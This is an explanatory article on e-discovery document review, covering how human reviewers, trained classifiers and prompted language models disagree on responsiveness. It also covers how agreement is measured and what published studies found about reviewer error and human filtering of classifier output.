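# Reviewer versus machine judgement in e-discovery: when human coders and a relevance classifier disagree, and how to settle it

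## How documents are reviewed, and where a reviewer and a classifier can disagree

Discovery is the stage of a civil lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence that the other side asks for. Most of that evidence is now electronic (email, text messages, spreadsheets, scanned paper), and lawyers call finding it and handing it over electronic discovery, or e-discovery. A company that receives a demand for documents may hold millions of files and has to decide which ones the demand covers. People make some of those decisions and software makes others, and when both judge the same document, they often disagree.

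In US federal courts, the process starts with a request for production. Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, *Producing Documents, Electronically Stored Information, and Tangible Things*, one party may ask another for documents in its "possession, custody, or control". For example, a hospital suing the maker of an infusion pump might ask for all documents from 2021 to 2023 concerning complaints about the pump's battery. A document that answers the request is *responsive*, and the manufacturer must produce it unless it is privileged, as confidential correspondence between lawyer and client usually is. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, stress that this duty covers every responsive document, including those that will never matter at trial. Lawyers often use "relevant" as a synonym for "responsive", but Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting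 and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, use "relevant" for documents that bear on the subject of the dispute and "responsive" for those that a party would have to produce on request.

As Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Rule 26(b)(1) limits this duty to unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". Proportionality depends on factors such as the money and issues at stake, the parties' resources and the burden of the search. Rule 26(g) enforces the duty by requiring someone to sign every response, certifying that it follows the rules and is not unreasonable. Courts expect a reasonable search, not a perfect one. The requesting party is still at a disadvantage, because it has to write its request without seeing the collection, and its opponent then decides what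 the request covers.

For a long time, the only way to answer a discovery request was to read every document. First-pass reviewers, often lawyers on short contracts, recorded a decision on each document, known as its *coding*, by following written instructions called a *coding protocol*. Oard and Webber quote an industry average of 50 to 60 documents an hour, so a million documents would take one person roughly 20,000 hours. In one case that Ahmadia and colleagues cite, handling 322,524 documents cost $791,700. Review is still the most expensive part of discovery, according to Guruli (2026) in *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review*, an American Bar Association primer. That expense is the reason for using a *classifier*, software that scores or labels documents for responsiveness. Review that uses one is called *technology-assisted review*, or TAR, which a US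 federal court first approved in 2012. A classifier can be used in a review in three ways.

### Trained once, on a coded set

The oldest commercial method, TAR 1.0, separates training from review. Lawyers first decide what the requests cover. Emory, Pickens and Louis (2024), in *TAR 1 Reference Model*, distinguish this scope from the coding protocol used to apply it. A team may reword the protocol if reviewers find it confusing, but if the scope changes partway through, the classifier's predictions and the measurements of its accuracy may both be wrong.

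A *subject-matter expert*, a lawyer who knows the case, then codes two groups of documents, a training set and a control set. The software learns from the training set which language features go with a responsive coding. The control set is a random sample kept out of training. The team compares the classifier's labels for the control set with the expert's coding, and the expert codes more training documents until another round would bring little improvement. The team then freezes the classifier and runs it over the whole collection. Someone picks a cutoff score. Documents below the cutoff make up the *null set*, which the team leaves unread and presumes non-responsive. Documents above it go to first-pass reviewers or, in some matters, into the production without anyone reading them for responsiveness.

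The expert and the classifier both code the documents in the control set, and by convention every mismatch counts as the classifier's mistake. Above the cutoff, a first-pass reviewer may reject a document that the classifier selected. That reviewer is often not the expert whose coding trained the classifier, so the disagreement may be between two lawyers, with the classifier applying what it learned from one of them. Below the cutoff, normally only the classifier has coded the documents, so a disagreement can appear only if someone reads a sample of them, known as the null set.

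### Trained continuously

In *continuous active learning* (CAL, also called TAR 2.0), review and training are the same activity. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, give the loop in detail:

1. Find one relevant document by searching, or write an artificial one from the description of the topic.
2. Add 100 random documents from the collection, provisionally labelled non-relevant, and train the classifier on the result. Then take the 100 out again.
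3. Give a reviewer the highest-scoring documents that nobody has yet coded. The opening batch is a single document, and batches grow by about a tenth each time.
4. Add the reviewer's coding to the training set and return to step 2, until the review has found enough.

Some commercial versions mix random documents into the queue so that reviewers can still find topics missed early on. In 2020 Grossman and Cormack described CAL as the industry standard, but they own the trademark on the name and so have an interest in promoting it. According to Guruli's primer, the choice between the two kinds of training depends on the size and richness of the collection, the timeline and the definition of relevance.

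Under CAL, the classifier has already scored every document a reviewer opens, and the reviewer's coding immediately overrides that score. The coding also becomes a training example, so mistakenly coding a relevant document as not relevant can push similar documents down the ranking.

A classifier's score can conflict with a reviewer's decision only if someone has set a threshold for responsiveness. CAL always serves the most promising documents that remain, and towards the end of a review most of those are non-responsive, so a reviewer who rejects nineteen out of twenty at that stage is not contradicting the software. Given a threshold, a document that scores 95 out of 100 but was coded non-responsive is a conflict, and so is one coded responsive that scores 5 after the last round of training. Conflicts over low-scoring documents go unnoticed unless somebody compares the final scores with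 the existing coding.

### Prompted with a coding protocol

Generative AI review replaces the coded examples with instructions. A large language model receives a description of what counts as responsive, the text of a document and a required answer format. It returns a label, usually with a reason and citations to the text. Emory and colleagues treat this as TAR 1.0 with a different classifier. Lawyers still define the scope, someone still codes a control set, and the team still compares the model's labels with the human ones before running the model on all the documents. But while the older software improves by adjusting itself to more examples, here a person studies the project's documents and the model's results, then rewrites the prompt. Emory and colleagues would therefore keep the prompt writer from seeing any of the control set, because a prompt tuned to those documents would make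 the test unreliable.

The prompt writer also interprets the request, as the expert and the first-pass reviewers do. The law firm Redgrave ran a comparison on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and argue that the published scores may partly reflect how closely each group's idea of responsiveness matched the expert's, rather than any difference in technology.

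Prompted classifiers also tend to sort documents into a few grades instead of ranking them finely. The categories used by the tool in the Redgrave study included "highly responsive", "responsive", "marginal" and "error". If a reviewer rejected a document that the tool graded marginal, whether the two disagreed depended on whether the lawyers had chosen to count marginal documents as responsive.

### Four combinations of two decisions

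In an invented example, a reviewer and a classifier each judge all 1,000 documents in a collection without seeing the other's answers. According to the *reference coding*, the coding against which a review is measured, 100 of the documents are responsive. This setup is rare outside experiments, but it makes the possible outcomes clear.

| | Classifier: responsive | Classifier: non-responsive |
|---|---|---|
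| **Reviewer: responsive** | 65 documents, 60 of them responsive under the reference coding | 25 documents, 10 of them responsive |
| **Reviewer: non-responsive** | 55 documents, 20 of them responsive | 855 documents, 10 of them responsive |

*Richness* is the share of the collection that is responsive, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. *Recall* is the share of all responsive documents that a review identifies. The classifier identified 60 + 20 = 80 of the 100, so its recall is 80%. *Precision* is the share of the documents identified as responsive that are responsive. The classifier labelled 65 + 55 = 120 documents responsive, and 80 of them were, so its precision is 67%. The reviewer had lower recall (70 of 100, or 70%) but higher precision (70 of 90, or 78%).

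*Elusion* is the share of the null set that is responsive. If the lawyers had relied on the classifier alone, the null set would have held 25 + 855 = 880 documents, 20 of them responsive, for an elusion of 2.3%. Those 20 documents are nonetheless a fifth of everything the other side was entitled to. Elusion can be low even when recall is poor, because elusion divides the missed documents by the whole null set, while recall divides the responsive documents found by all the responsive documents in the collection. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example of a million-document collection with 5% elusion and only 55% recall. Where richness is 1%, a classifier that rejected every document would have an elusion of 1% and a recall of zero.

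In the table, the reviewer and the classifier disagree about 80 documents. The reference coding matches the reviewer on 45 of them and the classifier on 35, so always following either one would produce dozens of errors. Both also missed the same 10 responsive documents and wrongly accepted the same 5 others, and comparing their labels would not reveal these 15 errors.

A working review team would not see all the disagreements in this table. The 25 documents that only the reviewer accepted would be in the null set, which reviewers do not normally open. Most of the disagreements that a team sees are therefore over documents that the software selected and a person rejected.

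### What each kind of mistake costs

Leaving out a responsive document can breach the duty to make a reasonable search, and a court can penalise a party for it. The omission is also hard for the requesting party to detect, since it does not know what is missing. One missed document does not make a search unreasonable, but a pattern of missed documents might, particularly if they all concern the same subject.

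Wrongly including a document mainly adds expense and risks exposing confidential information. Somebody may have to read it and check it for privilege, and if it goes out unread, it may reveal trade secrets or personal information that nobody asked for. Lawyers screen separately for such material, often by keyword, but Emory and colleagues warn that this can miss sensitive documents that lack the expected words. The law allows a party to claw back privileged documents it released by accident, but Oard and Webber observe that an opponent who has read one may be unable to disregard what they learned. Courts can also penalise a party for producing so much non-responsive material that it buries what the other side needs.

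Choosing whether to follow the reviewer or the classifier is also a choice between these risks. For the 55 documents in the table that the classifier accepted and the reviewer rejected, following the reviewer keeps 35 non-responsive documents out of the production but loses 20 responsive ones. Following the classifier means producing all 55. If the manufacturer produces only what both accepted, *end-to-end recall*, the recall of the whole process, falls to 60%, while precision rises to 92%. Producing whatever either accepted raises recall to 90% and lowers precision to 62%.

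That arithmetic depends on a reference coding, which a team in the middle of a review does not have for most of its documents. When the reviewer and the classifier disagree, the team has only two conflicting labels. At least one is wrong if the request has a definite meaning, but it may not have one. An engineer at the pump company writes to a colleague, "is the charging thing back?" The protocol may never have addressed whether such a message concerns a *complaint*. The reviewer and the classifier may also have assessed different text. Oard and Webber give the example of an email whose entire text is "sure — let's do it!", which means nothing without the message it answers. A reviewer who reads the whole thread and a classifier that scores the email alone could reach opposite answers without either making a mistake about the text it was given.

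An expert can also be wrong. In the Redgrave study, the expert found 73 responsive documents in a random sample of 1,000, and the first-pass reviewers had coded about a third of those as non-responsive. Cormack and Grossman do not conclude that either side's review was unreasonable. A disagreement means that at least one decision departs from the standard or that the standard is unclear. The practical problem is finding out which, for what may be thousands of documents, without paying to have the whole collection read again.

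## How often careful reviewers disagree, and how much of it is error

When reviewers and a classifier disagree over thousands of documents, the team needs to know how often two people would have disagreed over the same documents. Researchers have measured this with intelligence analysts, contract lawyers, law firms and a state archivist. People disagree with each other often enough that a reviewer's disagreement with the classifier is, on its own, weak evidence that the classifier is wrong.

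### Raw agreement and overlap

The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of all documents that two assessors label the same way. In the invented example of 1,000 documents, the reviewer and the classifier gave the same label to 65 + 855 = 920, so their raw agreement is 92%. Nearly all of that comes from the 855 documents that neither called responsive. *Overlap*, also called the Jaccard index, leaves those documents out. It is the number of documents that both assessors call responsive, divided by the number that at least one calls responsive. In the example it is 65 / (65 + 25 + 55), or 0.45.

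Raw agreement is misleading when few documents are responsive, because two assessors who each reject almost all the documents will agree on most of them. If 2% of a collection is responsive, someone who rejects every document without opening it will agree with a perfect reviewer 98% of the time, but their overlap will be zero because they have no documents marked responsive in common.

Overlap follows directly from precision and recall. Take one assessor's coding as the reference and score the other assessor against it. Let *a* be the number of documents that both call responsive. Precision *P* is *a* divided by the number that the second assessor calls responsive, so that number is *a*/*P*. Recall *R* is *a* divided by the number that the reference calls responsive, so that number is *a*/*R*. Adding the two counts the shared documents twice, so the number that at least one assessor calls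 responsive is *a*/*P* + *a*/*R* − *a*. Dividing *a* by this gives:

overlap = 1 / (1/*P* + 1/*R* − 1)

If one assessor has 70% precision and 70% recall measured against another, their overlap is 1 / (1.43 + 1.43 − 1), or about 0.54. Treating the other assessor as the reference swaps precision and recall but doesn't change the overlap, so overlap can't be used to tell which assessor is right.

The 0.54 assumes that one of the two codings is correct. If both reviewers make mistakes and each scores 70% against the correct coding, they will overlap less with each other. Suppose a large collection holds 1,000 responsive documents, and each reviewer finds 700 of them and wrongly accepts 300 others. If their mistakes are independent, they share about 490 of the responsive documents and almost none of the wrong ones. Together they have marked about 1,510 documents, so the overlap is 0.32. In practice,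 reviewers make some of the same mistakes, which raises the figure a little. Cormack and Grossman, in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (2017), regard 70% recall and 70% precision as consistent with what the literature reports about human assessors. An overlap of about a third between two competent reviewers is therefore unsurprising.

Richness also affects overlap. Suppose a reviewer finds 80% of the responsive documents and wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. In a collection of 100,000 documents, 10% of them responsive, that reviewer's overlap with a perfect reference is 0.73. If only 1% are responsive, overlap falls to 0.40, because the reviewer accepts 990 wrong documents along with 800 right ones. The reviewer is equally careful in both cases, and raw agreement rises from 97.1% to 98.8%. Some studies therefore add Cohen's kappa, which subtracts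 the agreement expected by chance, given how often each assessor uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

### Retired analysts

The best-known measurement of how often reviewers disagree comes from outside the law. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards agency NIST, tests search systems on shared collections, and human assessors decide which documents are relevant. For Voorhees's *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), two more assessors independently judged documents for each search topic that a primary assessor had already covered. There were 14 assessors, according to NIST, and Cormack and Grossman say most of NIST's assessors were former National Security Agency analysts.

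Barnett and Godjevac's *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?* (2011) reports overlaps of 0.42, 0.49 and 0.43 for the three pairs of assessors. Voorhees concluded that 65% precision at 65% recall was a practical upper bound for a search system, because people agree with one another at about that level. Those percentages correspond to an overlap of 0.48.

Cormack and Grossman's 2026 reanalysis of the Redgrave data gives lower overlaps for the retired analysts, 0.295 and 0.350, and does not explain the difference. One possible cause is the choice of documents, which could give high-ranked and low-ranked documents different weight in the two calculations. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* reports a strong and consistent correlation between how high search systems rank a document and how likely assessors are to disagree about it, so different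 weights could produce different overlaps from the same people.

Voorhees found that the systems ranked in much the same order whichever assessor's judgements she used. That is good enough for choosing between search engines, but a lawyer who certifies a production has to defend an absolute level of recall, and NIST cautions that absolute scores change when the assessor changes.

### A merger review done again

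The largest legal experiment used documents from a real review. When the telephone company Verizon bought its rival MCI, the US Department of Justice demanded documents before it would clear the merger. Verizon's 225 lawyers worked through 1.6 million items in about four months, seven days a week and 16 hours a day, at a cost of $13.6 million. About two years later, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2009), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, gave a random sample of 5,000 of the documents to two new teams of five experienced reviewers. Neither team saw the original coding. Two commercial classifiers also labelled the whole usable collection of 1.8 million documents.

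The original lawyers marked 488 of the 5,000 documents responsive. The table compares each later effort with their decisions. Its last column gives the highest possible overlap, given how many documents each side marked responsive.

| Compared with the original review | Share called responsive | Raw agreement | Overlap | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 24.2% | 75.6% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
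| Team B | 28.8% | 72.0% | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Teams A and B, after a senior litigator settled their conflicts | 19.1% | 79.8% | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Classifier C | 16.0% | 83.2% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Classifier D | 16.9% | 83.6% | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Rejecting everything unread | 0% | 90.2% | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who judged these efforts by raw agreement would prefer the last row.

The new teams accepted far more documents than the original lawyers had, which by itself rules out a high overlap with theirs. But this does not fully explain the disagreement. Teams A and B accepted similar numbers of documents, so their overlap could have been as high as 0.84, but it was only 0.28, with a kappa of 0.24. Team B rejected more than half of the 1,209 documents that Team A accepted.

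Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and one of the study's three authors, then ruled on the 1,487 documents that divided the two teams. He sided with Team A on 796 and with Team B on 691, so neither team was clearly better. He called only about a quarter of the disputed documents responsive. His rulings removed many responsive calls that may have been false alarms, but the overlap with the original review barely changed.

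Both classifiers came closer to the original coding than either human team did. Roitblat and colleagues took this as support for the idea that machine categorisation is no less accurate than a team of reviewers. But one of the classifiers relied partly on the adjudicated decisions of Teams A and B, so it was not independent of them. Both classifiers also accepted fewer documents than the teams did, closer to the original lawyers' 10%, which may explain some of their advantage. Roitblat and colleagues also doubted that the original review was reliable enough to show which documents were truly relevant. The experiment does show that a classifier can agree with a $13.6 million review at least as much as experienced lawyers do.

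### Seven teams, no winner

Barnett and Godjevac had data from a company's attempt to choose a document review provider. The company gave the same 28,209 documents to five providers and to lawyers at a law firm, whose coding was to serve as the standard. When the results were inconclusive, the company added coding by a second law firm. It eventually decided that neither firm's coding was accurate enough to be a standard, and it could not name a winner.

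The teams worked under fairly good conditions, each with six to 17 lawyers, about three hours of training on the subject, a written protocol and a binder of case materials. They coded each email and its attachments together as one family. After removing technical failures and inconsistently coded families, Barnett and Godjevac compared 12,130 families. All seven teams agreed on 43% of these, marking 9% of the total responsive and 34% non-responsive. The share each team marked responsive ranged from 23% to 54%.

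Barnett and Godjevac report that pairs of teams "overlapped" by 75% on average, and they wonder why Voorhees's analysts overlapped by only 42% to 49%. The two measures differ: theirs is raw agreement, while Voorhees's is the Jaccard index. Their Teams A and B agreed on 75% of families, but both accepted only 3,698 of the 6,723 families that at least one of them accepted, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.55. The index is 0.75 for the pair with the highest raw agreement and 0.38 for the pair with the lowest. Comparing these figures with the Verizon ones still somewhat favours Barnett and Godjevac's teams, because their collection was richer in relevant documents, which raises the overlap expected by chance. Two people who each accept half of all documents at random will have an overlap of 0.33.

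The pattern of disagreement also differs from the one in the Verizon sample. Team A accepted 3,851 families, and Team B accepted 96% of those plus another 2,872. Team B seems to have read the request more broadly, and one conversation about the protocol might have reduced the difference. In the Verizon sample, two teams accepted similar totals but largely different documents, so having one team read the request more broadly or narrowly would not have reconciled them.

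### One archivist, three times

Some of the disagreement between two reviewers comes from differences between the people themselves. Cormack and Grossman's 2017 study removed this source of disagreement by using a single reviewer. Roger Christman, Virginia's senior state records archivist, had reviewed 401,960 emails from former governor Tim Kaine's administration to decide which ones the public could see. He had decided, in turn, whether an email fell under a legal hold (an order to preserve evidence) concerning the Virginia Tech shooting, whether it was an archival record, and whether access to the record should be restricted.

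At least two years later, Christman reviewed 2,798 of the emails again without seeing his earlier answers. Cormack and Grossman had filled that sample with likely conflicts, and they weighted the results to estimate agreement across the collection. The overlap between Christman's old and new coding was 0.81 on the legal hold, 0.60 on archival records and 0.64 on restricted records.

These figures are higher than most that researchers have reported for two different people, but still well short of consistency. Precision and recall of 75% each give an overlap of 0.60, so if Christman's first coding were graded against his second, he would appear to have missed a quarter of the records, despite being an expert who read every email. The legal-hold figure corresponds to precision and recall of about 89% each.

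The classifier in the study was trained on Christman's first review, so its agreement with that review partly reflects the training. His second review is a fairer comparison. The classifier's overlap with it was 0.80, 0.62 and 0.56 on the three questions, roughly the same as the overlap between his two reviews. In the 2026 Redgrave data, by contrast, the overlap between the expert and the first-pass reviewers was 0.32.

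### Mistake or difference of opinion

Low overlap between reviewers does not show why they disagreed. If one of them made a mistake, a careful second reading can correct it. If the document can reasonably be interpreted in two ways, a second reading only replaces one opinion with another, and someone with authority over the case has to decide what the request means.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether reviewers differ mainly because of human error or because relevance is inherently fuzzy, a dispute that e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) describes as open. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), which repeats Voorhees's design on a newer collection, treats one expert's judgements as "equally plausible" as another's. Roitblat and colleagues distinguish random lapses, such as fatigue and wandering attention, from stable differences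 in how broadly lawyers choose to read a request. They quote lawyers who set the standard for TREC's 2008 legal exercise as saying that where to draw the line depends on the opponent, the risk of producing a document and what the party knows at the time.

The main evidence for human error comes from *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012), which starts with a game. Eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges in e-discovery, looked at 25 drawings of the letter T and picked those that were taller than wide, without using a ruler. Height and width differed by more than 5% in every drawing, so each had a right answer. The players gave nine different sets of answers, with accuracy from 48% to 96%. Two players agreed perfectly because neither picked any of the Ts, and both were right 64% of the time. The game shows that people can disagree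 widely about a question that has a definite answer, and can agree completely while being wrong, but it doesn't measure how hard documents are to judge.

For the documents themselves, Grossman and Cormack used TREC's 2009 legal exercise, which set seven mock requests for production. One asked for documents about destroying or retaining evidence, and another for documents about fantasy football. The process had three steps:

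1. Law students or contract lawyers coded about 7,000 documents for each request, 49,285 in all.
2. The research teams taking part, which had run their own searches, could appeal any coding they disagreed with. They appealed 2,976.
3. A senior lawyer known as the Topic Authority, who had written the coding guidelines for that request, ruled on each appeal. The Topic Authorities overturned 2,652 codings, or 89% of those appealed.

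The Topic Authorities overturned 29% of all the responsive codings but under 3% of the non-responsive ones. Cormack and Grossman argued in 2017 that this difference need not mean the first reviewers were incompetent. The documents those reviewers coded represented more than 700,000 non-relevant ones, and wrongly coding well under 1% of those as relevant is enough to produce thousands of false positives.

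Grossman and Cormack then sampled up to 50 overturned codings for each request and each direction of reversal, a little over 600 documents in total. Grossman or Cormack read each document against the request and the guidelines and put it in one of three categories. A document was "responsive" if no reasonable argument could place it outside the request, "non-responsive" if no reasonable argument could place it inside, and "arguable" if informed, reasonable people might differ.

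*Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) includes two emails that were clearly responsive. One, whose writer would "be shredding 'till 11am", matched the request about destroying evidence, although a contract lawyer had rejected it. The other demanded $80 in fantasy football dues and matched the football request. A message that used "rip it to shreds" figuratively was clearly non-responsive. An email about deleting spare copies of credit approval lists was arguable, because neither the request nor the guidelines made clear whether deleting a duplicate counts as destruction.

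| Topic Authority's ruling | Topic Authority clearly right | Arguable | Topic Authority clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed to responsive | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Changed to non-responsive | 89% | 3% | 8% |

By this count, well over 90% of the disputes had a right answer, and the first reviewer had usually missed it. Grossman and Cormack had expected the opposite. The rates varied by request. For the request about energy trading deals, 20% of the codings changed to responsive were arguable, and for the one about football, the Topic Authority was clearly wrong on 28% of the small group changed to non-responsive.

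### Whether the authors' judgement shaped the result

The 90% figure depends on one person's sense of what counts as a reasonable argument. Grossman and Cormack acknowledge that they both had earlier involvement with the material. Grossman had been the Topic Authority for the request about destroying evidence, and Cormack had competed in the 2009 exercise. Cormack, rather than Grossman, assessed the sample for her request, but he was still judging his co-author's rulings. The paper does not describe the main assessment as blind. Every sampled document came from a reversed decision, so anyone who knew which group a document belonged to also knew the Topic Authority's answer. Knowing that answer may make it easier to see why it is right.

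The sample may also have favoured clear mistakes, because teams had a reason to appeal the cases they expected to win. Grossman and Cormack argue that each stage of selection concentrated the controversial documents, but that is true only in comparison with the whole collection. The study also left out the 324 failed appeals, which might well include many borderline documents. Even if all 324 were arguable, the arguable share of appealed documents would rise only from about 5% to about 15%. Disagreements that nobody appealed are a bigger unknown. Grossman and Cormack assume that teams mostly agreed with the decisions they didn't appeal, and so estimate that about 0.45% of all assessed documents were arguable. That percentage is small partly because most of the documents were non-responsive, which also inflates raw agreement. It amounts to about 220 documents, compared with roughly 4,900 that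 ended up coded responsive.

The most revealing test covers only ten documents. When Cormack assessed documents for Grossman's request, he contradicted her on one and called nine arguable. Grossman then reconsidered all ten in random order, without seeing any earlier coding, and could now also answer "arguable". She repeated her original ruling on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable.

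Grossman agreed with Cormack about only one of the nine documents he considered arguable. She gave definite answers on the other eight, and three of those reversed her earlier definite answers. One of the three was the email about deleting spare copies, which she had judged non-responsive in 2009 and clearly responsive when she saw it again. These ten documents were the most doubtful of a hundred, so they are weak evidence of how often she erred overall. They do show that a lawyer can find a document clear on two occasions and reach opposite conclusions. Nobody ran the same blind test on the other 90 documents, on which Cormack had agreed with her.

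It is reasonable to conclude that plain mistakes made up most of the disputes the authors examined. They had predicted the other outcome, they published the documents and invited others to check them, and several of their examples are hard to dispute. One is a demand for fantasy football dues, which clearly concerns fantasy football. The exact share of mistakes is much less certain, and a blind assessment by outsiders could have put the share of arguable documents well above 5%.

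In Cormack and Grossman's later archivist study, however, Christman reviewed a third time the 901 emails on which his first two reviews had conflicted, again without seeing his earlier answers. His third set of decisions fell between the first two, leaning towards rejection, and he remarked that "this was a challenging review". Cormack and Grossman took this to mean that many of the emails were hard to classify, rather than randomly misclassified.

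The two findings are compatible if the mix of errors and hard cases depends on who made the first decision. Law students and contract lawyers applying someone else's guidelines make many simple mistakes. An archivist deciding questions from his own profession probably makes fewer, so difficult documents account for a larger share of the disagreements. A litigation team therefore cannot assume that 90% of its own disagreements are simple mistakes. The share might be that high if the first-pass reviewers were hurried and the protocol was clear. If an experienced lawyer has already coded the documents carefully, many of the remaining disagreements may require a decision about what the request means.

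## Deciding whether the person or the classifier has the final say

A team with thousands of disagreements cannot discuss each one, so it usually has to decide in advance whether the person's or the classifier's decision stands. In *filtered review*, a person checks the classifier's selections, and only the confirmed documents go into the production. In *unfiltered review*, the classifier's label stands, and nobody reads the selected documents for responsiveness.

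Documents the classifier rejects stay out of the production in both filtered and unfiltered review. In a filtered review, reviewers can only remove documents from the production, so their decisions can lower recall but cannot raise it. The filter usually improves precision, but it takes hours of reading. An unfiltered review avoids that reading and any further loss of recall, but the party produces every document the classifier wrongly marked relevant.

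### How recall shrinks from one stage to the next

End-to-end recall in a filtered review is the share of responsive documents that the classifier selects multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer accepts. If each share is 85%, recall is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. Out of 1,000 responsive documents, the classifier misses 150, the reviewer rejects about 128 of the other 850, and about 722 go to the opposing party. A lawyer who quoted the classifier's 85% as the recall of the production would overstate it by about 13 percentage points.

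Losses at earlier stages reduce recall in the same way. If search terms had already discarded a tenth of the responsive documents, end-to-end recall would be 65%. To reach 75% with this reviewer and no search terms, the classifier would have to find 88% of the responsive documents.

The second share has to be measured on the documents that the classifier selected, not on the whole collection. In the invented example of 1,000 documents, the reviewer recognised 70% of all the responsive documents but 75% (60 of 80) of the responsive ones that the classifier had selected. Multiplying the classifier's 80% recall by 70% gives 56%, but the true end-to-end recall was 60%. People and classifiers tend to find the same obvious documents, so multiplying two separately measured recalls will often give too low an answer.

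### An argument over one very large production

The dispute about the human filter grew out of an older one about whether lawyers needed to read every document. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) compared two teams from the TREC 2009 legal exercise that had searched with the help of software against an estimate of how TREC's law students and contract lawyers would have done if they had read the entire collection. They concluded that the two teams had done better while examining only a small fraction of the documents.

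In *Humans Against the Machines* (2020), Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues objected that many lawyers had taken this as proof that software outperforms people. Human reviewers had helped the two teams, so nobody could tell how much of the teams' high precision came from the software. The teams also had not consistently beaten the first-pass assessors on recall.

Keeling and colleagues then ran their own test of the filter on a real matter with more than 10 million documents. They set the classifier's cutoff to capture an estimated 75% of the responsive documents, and first-pass reviewers read the documents that scored above it. In a random sample of 1,602 of those documents, the reviewers had accepted 1,384 and rejected 218. Subject-matter experts recoded the sample blind and found that 57 of the 218 rejected documents were responsive. According to the article, human review raised precision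 from 80.69% to 96.4% and lowered recall by only 2.67 points.

The 96.4% figure for precision after human review was a mistake. That precision depends on how many of the 1,384 accepted documents were responsive, a count the article's table gave as "N/A". Grossman and Cormack (2021) inferred it in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*. If the classifier's precision was 80.69%, the sample held about 1,293 responsive documents. Subtracting the 57 that reviewers wrongly rejected leaves 1,236 among the accepted ones. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021), in *Humans Against the Machines*, a reply under the same title, admitted the miscalculation and supplied the real count of 1,190.

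| Effect of human review | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original article, Keeling and colleagues | 80.69% | 96.4% | 75% | 72.33% |
| Critics' estimate, Grossman and Cormack | 80.69% | 89.31% | 75% | 71.69% |
| Corrected count, Keeling and colleagues | 77.84% | 85.98% | 75% | 71.57% |

The corrected count is also a real example of recall multiplying. The reviewers accepted 1,190 of the 1,247 responsive documents in the sample, or 95.43%, and 0.75 × 0.9543 gives an overall recall of 71.57%. The reviewers' errors therefore lowered the production's recall by only about three and a half points. The experts agreed with the reviewers on 161 of the 218 documents where the reviewers overruled the classifier, or about three quarters.

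By then the two sides hardly disagreed about the facts. Grossman and Cormack called it an "unremarkable conclusion" that human review gains precision but loses recall, and added that one case study without confidence intervals could not show that either method was better. Keeling and colleagues replied that in a production of about four million documents, eight points of precision kept hundreds of thousands of non-responsive documents from going to the opponent. How much that matters depends on what the documents contain. Keeling and colleagues' 2020 article had itself described recall as more important than precision to lawyers, regulators and courts.

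Keeling and colleagues also estimated that the production as a whole reached 92.7% recall. They had to produce emails and attachments in the same family as a selected document, even if those scored below the cutoff, which brought in many responsive documents that the classifier had ranked low. But the calculation, as they describe it, subtracts only the responsive documents left in the null set. It seems to ignore those that reviewers wrongly rejected, so the true figure was probably a few points lower.

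Another argument from the 2020 article is weaker. In the same matter, 42% of the 1,015 documents that became deposition exhibits had scored below 90 out of 100, and Keeling and colleagues concluded that classifiers cannot reliably find the most important documents. But the classifier was trained to predict responsiveness, not importance, and a document can score well below 90 and still clear the cutoff. A human filter would not have recovered any exhibit that fell below the cutoff, because the filter's reviewers see only the documents the classifier selects.

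### Contract lawyers against a language model

By 2026 Keeling was co-managing partner of the law firm Redgrave. In June of that year the firm published a working paper, *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, reporting an experiment whose results favoured the software. The experiment compared two products from the vendor Relativity: an active-learning tool combined with human reviewers, and aiR for Review, which uses a language model to label documents.

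The 45,004 documents came from a public archive of the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that Redgrave deliberately chose a hard test. To count as responsive, a document had to contain evidence of complying with, violating or recklessly disregarding federal requirements, not just mention opioids or sales.

For the conventional review, a team of 24 contract lawyers read 34,409 documents in the order set by the active-learning tool, taking 1,123 hours over seven business days. The lawyers worked for the review company Cimplifi under Redgrave's supervision and, according to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), did not know they were part of a study. They later coded the remaining 10,595 documents. For the other review, Redgrave wrote prompts and aiR labelled the whole collection, which took about 18 hours of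 attorney time. A subject-matter expert then coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the results of either review and found 73 responsive.

| Measured against the expert | Recall (95% interval) | Precision (95% interval) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning, each selection confirmed by a reviewer | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) | 1,123 |
| aiR, label left to stand | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 18 |

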